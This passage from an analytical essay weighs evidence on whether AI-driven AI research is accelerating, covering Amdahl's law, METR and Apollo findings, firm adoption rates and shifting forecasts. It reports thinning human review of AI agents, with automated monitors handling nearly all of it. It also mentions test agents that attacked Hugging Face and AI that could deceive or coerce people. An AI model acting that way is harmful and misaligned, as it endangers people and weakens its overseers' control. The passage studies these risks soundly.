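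This calculation is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who applied it to processors in 1967. It also shows how much a company gains by shrinking the part that AI can't speed up.

| Share of the work that stays slow | Speed of the whole, if the rest is 100 times faster |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 times |
| 10% | 9.2 times |
| 5% | 17 times |
| 1% | 50 times |
| None | 100 times |

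Bottlenecks therefore slow progress a great deal, but they also give companies a growing reason to remove them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, makes this point about human supervision. It cites a figure from Anthropic that its AI model Claude spends about 80% of a working session waiting for a person to respond. Making Claude infinitely fast would speed up such a session only 1.25 times, whereas removing the wait would speed it up five times. The easiest way to remove the wait is to have another AI system respond instead, which leaves no person supervising the work.

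Some slow steps don't involve people. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a company that trained each model from scratch after finishing the last could produce only about four generations a year, however clever its researchers. It could partly avoid the delay by improving models it had already trained. With enough computers, it could also run several projects at once, which would produce more results without making any single project faster.

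Computing power may be the hardest limit to avoid. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If experiments have to grow along with the models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot cause an explosion, but it might if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

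Data could be another limit. AI can check its own answers in mathematics and programming, so it can generate much of its own training material in those subjects. In biology, it may have to wait for cells to grow before an experiment produces data.

Laboratories also depend on outside money. Computing power for training has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and at the lower rate it would grow about a thousandfold in five more years. Cunningham and colleagues say most of the money comes from investors rather than customers, so slow adoption could eventually stop research by disappointing investors. Local opposition can also stop research, and opponents in the United States forced developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. However, the companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which would be surprising if hardly anyone found their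 products useful.

### Capability and adoption in 2026

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its use. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

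Success half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. If a job consists of ten such tasks and the outcomes are independent, the model will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If it were 99% reliable on each task, it would complete all ten about 90% of the time. This helps explain why a model can do remarkable things in a test and still be of little use to a firm.

Firms have adopted AI more gradually. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would be using it in early 2031. Adoption often speeds up in the middle, so firms may reach that point sooner, but using AI somewhere in a firm is much easier than reorganising the firm around it. So far,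 these figures fit the view that AI is a normal technology well.

Adoption has been much faster inside the AI laboratories. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its programs, and that OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 days of AI work for each day of human work. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February and about $600 a day by late August.

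Anthropic also says the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by its own models. These numbers measure how much work AI does, and a company can do much more work without making much more progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody claims its models were improving eight times as fast.

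The figures on human review are more worrying for Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which depends on people supervising AI. Pistillo and colleagues write that Anthropic's monitoring programs flag one or two in every thousand records of its agents' activity, or about 100,000 a week, and that people read about 50 of those. That is at most about one record in a million. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model, so they have not lost control. But a company that finds supervision expensive has evidently been willing to hand most of it to machines, even though AI systems still make serious mistakes.

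### Whether the loop sustains itself

Companies have used computers to design better computers for decades, so a feedback loop alone is nothing new. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the computing power for training stayed the same. Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and multiplies three quantities:

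- how much software improves when research effort grows (about 1, since both had roughly tripled each year)
- how much research effort grows when AI gains one point on the index
- how much AI gains on the index when software improves (about 6.5)

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. That requires the unknown middle quantity to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive.

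Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Reaching 15% per point would have required them to become about nine times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so in September 2026 the economists concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

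They stressed that the estimate was rough and that the effect of each extra point was growing. In an earlier note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Because the 9% is an average, it also does not show any recent rise, and the latest few points may have helped researchers far more than the first few did.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence, drawn from eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was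 not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help.

The result depends on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are treated, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is sensible, but the removal means outsiders have to rely on METR for much of the finding.

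A doubled pace is a large change in one year, but it is only a fifth of the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe. It also does not show that the loop sustains itself, because better tools could double the pace once without raising it further. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. It also heard that AI still advanced research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone.

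The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double their rating from a few months earlier. That doubling would pass the threshold of 15% a point if the newer model scored less than five points higher. But the ratings came from informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Also, twelve times the output from each person does not make the whole company twelve times as fast.

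There is also direct evidence that AI runs out of easy improvements. Programmers have long competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already excellent entry, they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such a system to a robot that helps pick apples. If it can reach only the lower branches, it will clear them quickly and then stop, so the number of apples it picks in the first hour is a poor guide to how much of the tree it can pick. However, a more capable system might arrive next year and make improvements that current ones cannot.

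### An explosion that stays indoors

Fast research and slow adoption could happen together. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI might become superb at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while improving slowly at running a school. Progress in AI laboratories would then accelerate without much effect on economic growth, at least for a while.

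Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt an early break in growth. It also makes a gradual loss of human control through dependence on AI less likely soon, since people cannot depend on systems they don't use. It offers much less protection against systems that cause harm without being adopted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so the attack did not require other organizations to adopt them. If a laboratory built a system able to threaten human survival, the share of firms using AI would make little difference to the danger.

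Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that power in the outside world also takes time to acquire. A program that designs a weapon still needs materials, equipment and somebody or something to build it. This is a reasonable argument against a catastrophe within days of a breakthrough, but it depends on how easily machines can deceive, pay or coerce people, which adoption figures do not measure.

### What the two sides agree on

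Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explaining why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. In November 2025 they nevertheless published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The article begins with their disagreement. The *AI 2027* side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with a sharp acceleration around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement, year by year.

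The two sides in the debate between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agreed on more than those titles suggest. Both expected AI to be at least as important as the internet, and to be a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of AGI. They thought such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They also thought that AI might still fail at some everyday tasks at the end of the decade. They agreed that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue what people want, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

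This narrows the dispute to whether strong AGI is near and whether automated research would bring it suddenly. Someone can therefore agree that AI is a normal technology in 2026 without predicting that it will still be one in 2036.

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In 2026 a contributor to Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, AI was adding only 17% as much to the speed of research as it had predicted. In August the project moved its forecast slightly earlier, and in November it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

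In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's report as showing progress several months ahead of the original scenario. It is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but estimates that move this much within a year are a poor basis for confidence in 2027 or any other date.

Slow adoption today doesn't show that AI is a normal technology, because both sides expected it before strong AGI. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a useful test, although people could disagree about how many failures to allow.

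| What to observe | Would favour normal technology | Would favour *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress in laboratories | Settles near twice the old rate, or falls back | Keeps rising without faster growth in computing power or staff |
| Research that people still do | Choosing directions stays slow and human for years | AI takes over the choice of directions, and progress jumps |
| Tasks without easily checked answers | Improve far more slowly than programming | Improve almost as fast |
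| Firms that could replace whole jobs | Take many years to do so | Do so within months |

The laboratories could settle part of the argument by publishing how much of their research budget they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues say almost no data exist on spending on these AI systems, although their estimate of the feedback loop depends on it. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their staff, or only their computers. If extra staff would achieve little without extra computers, then millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers.
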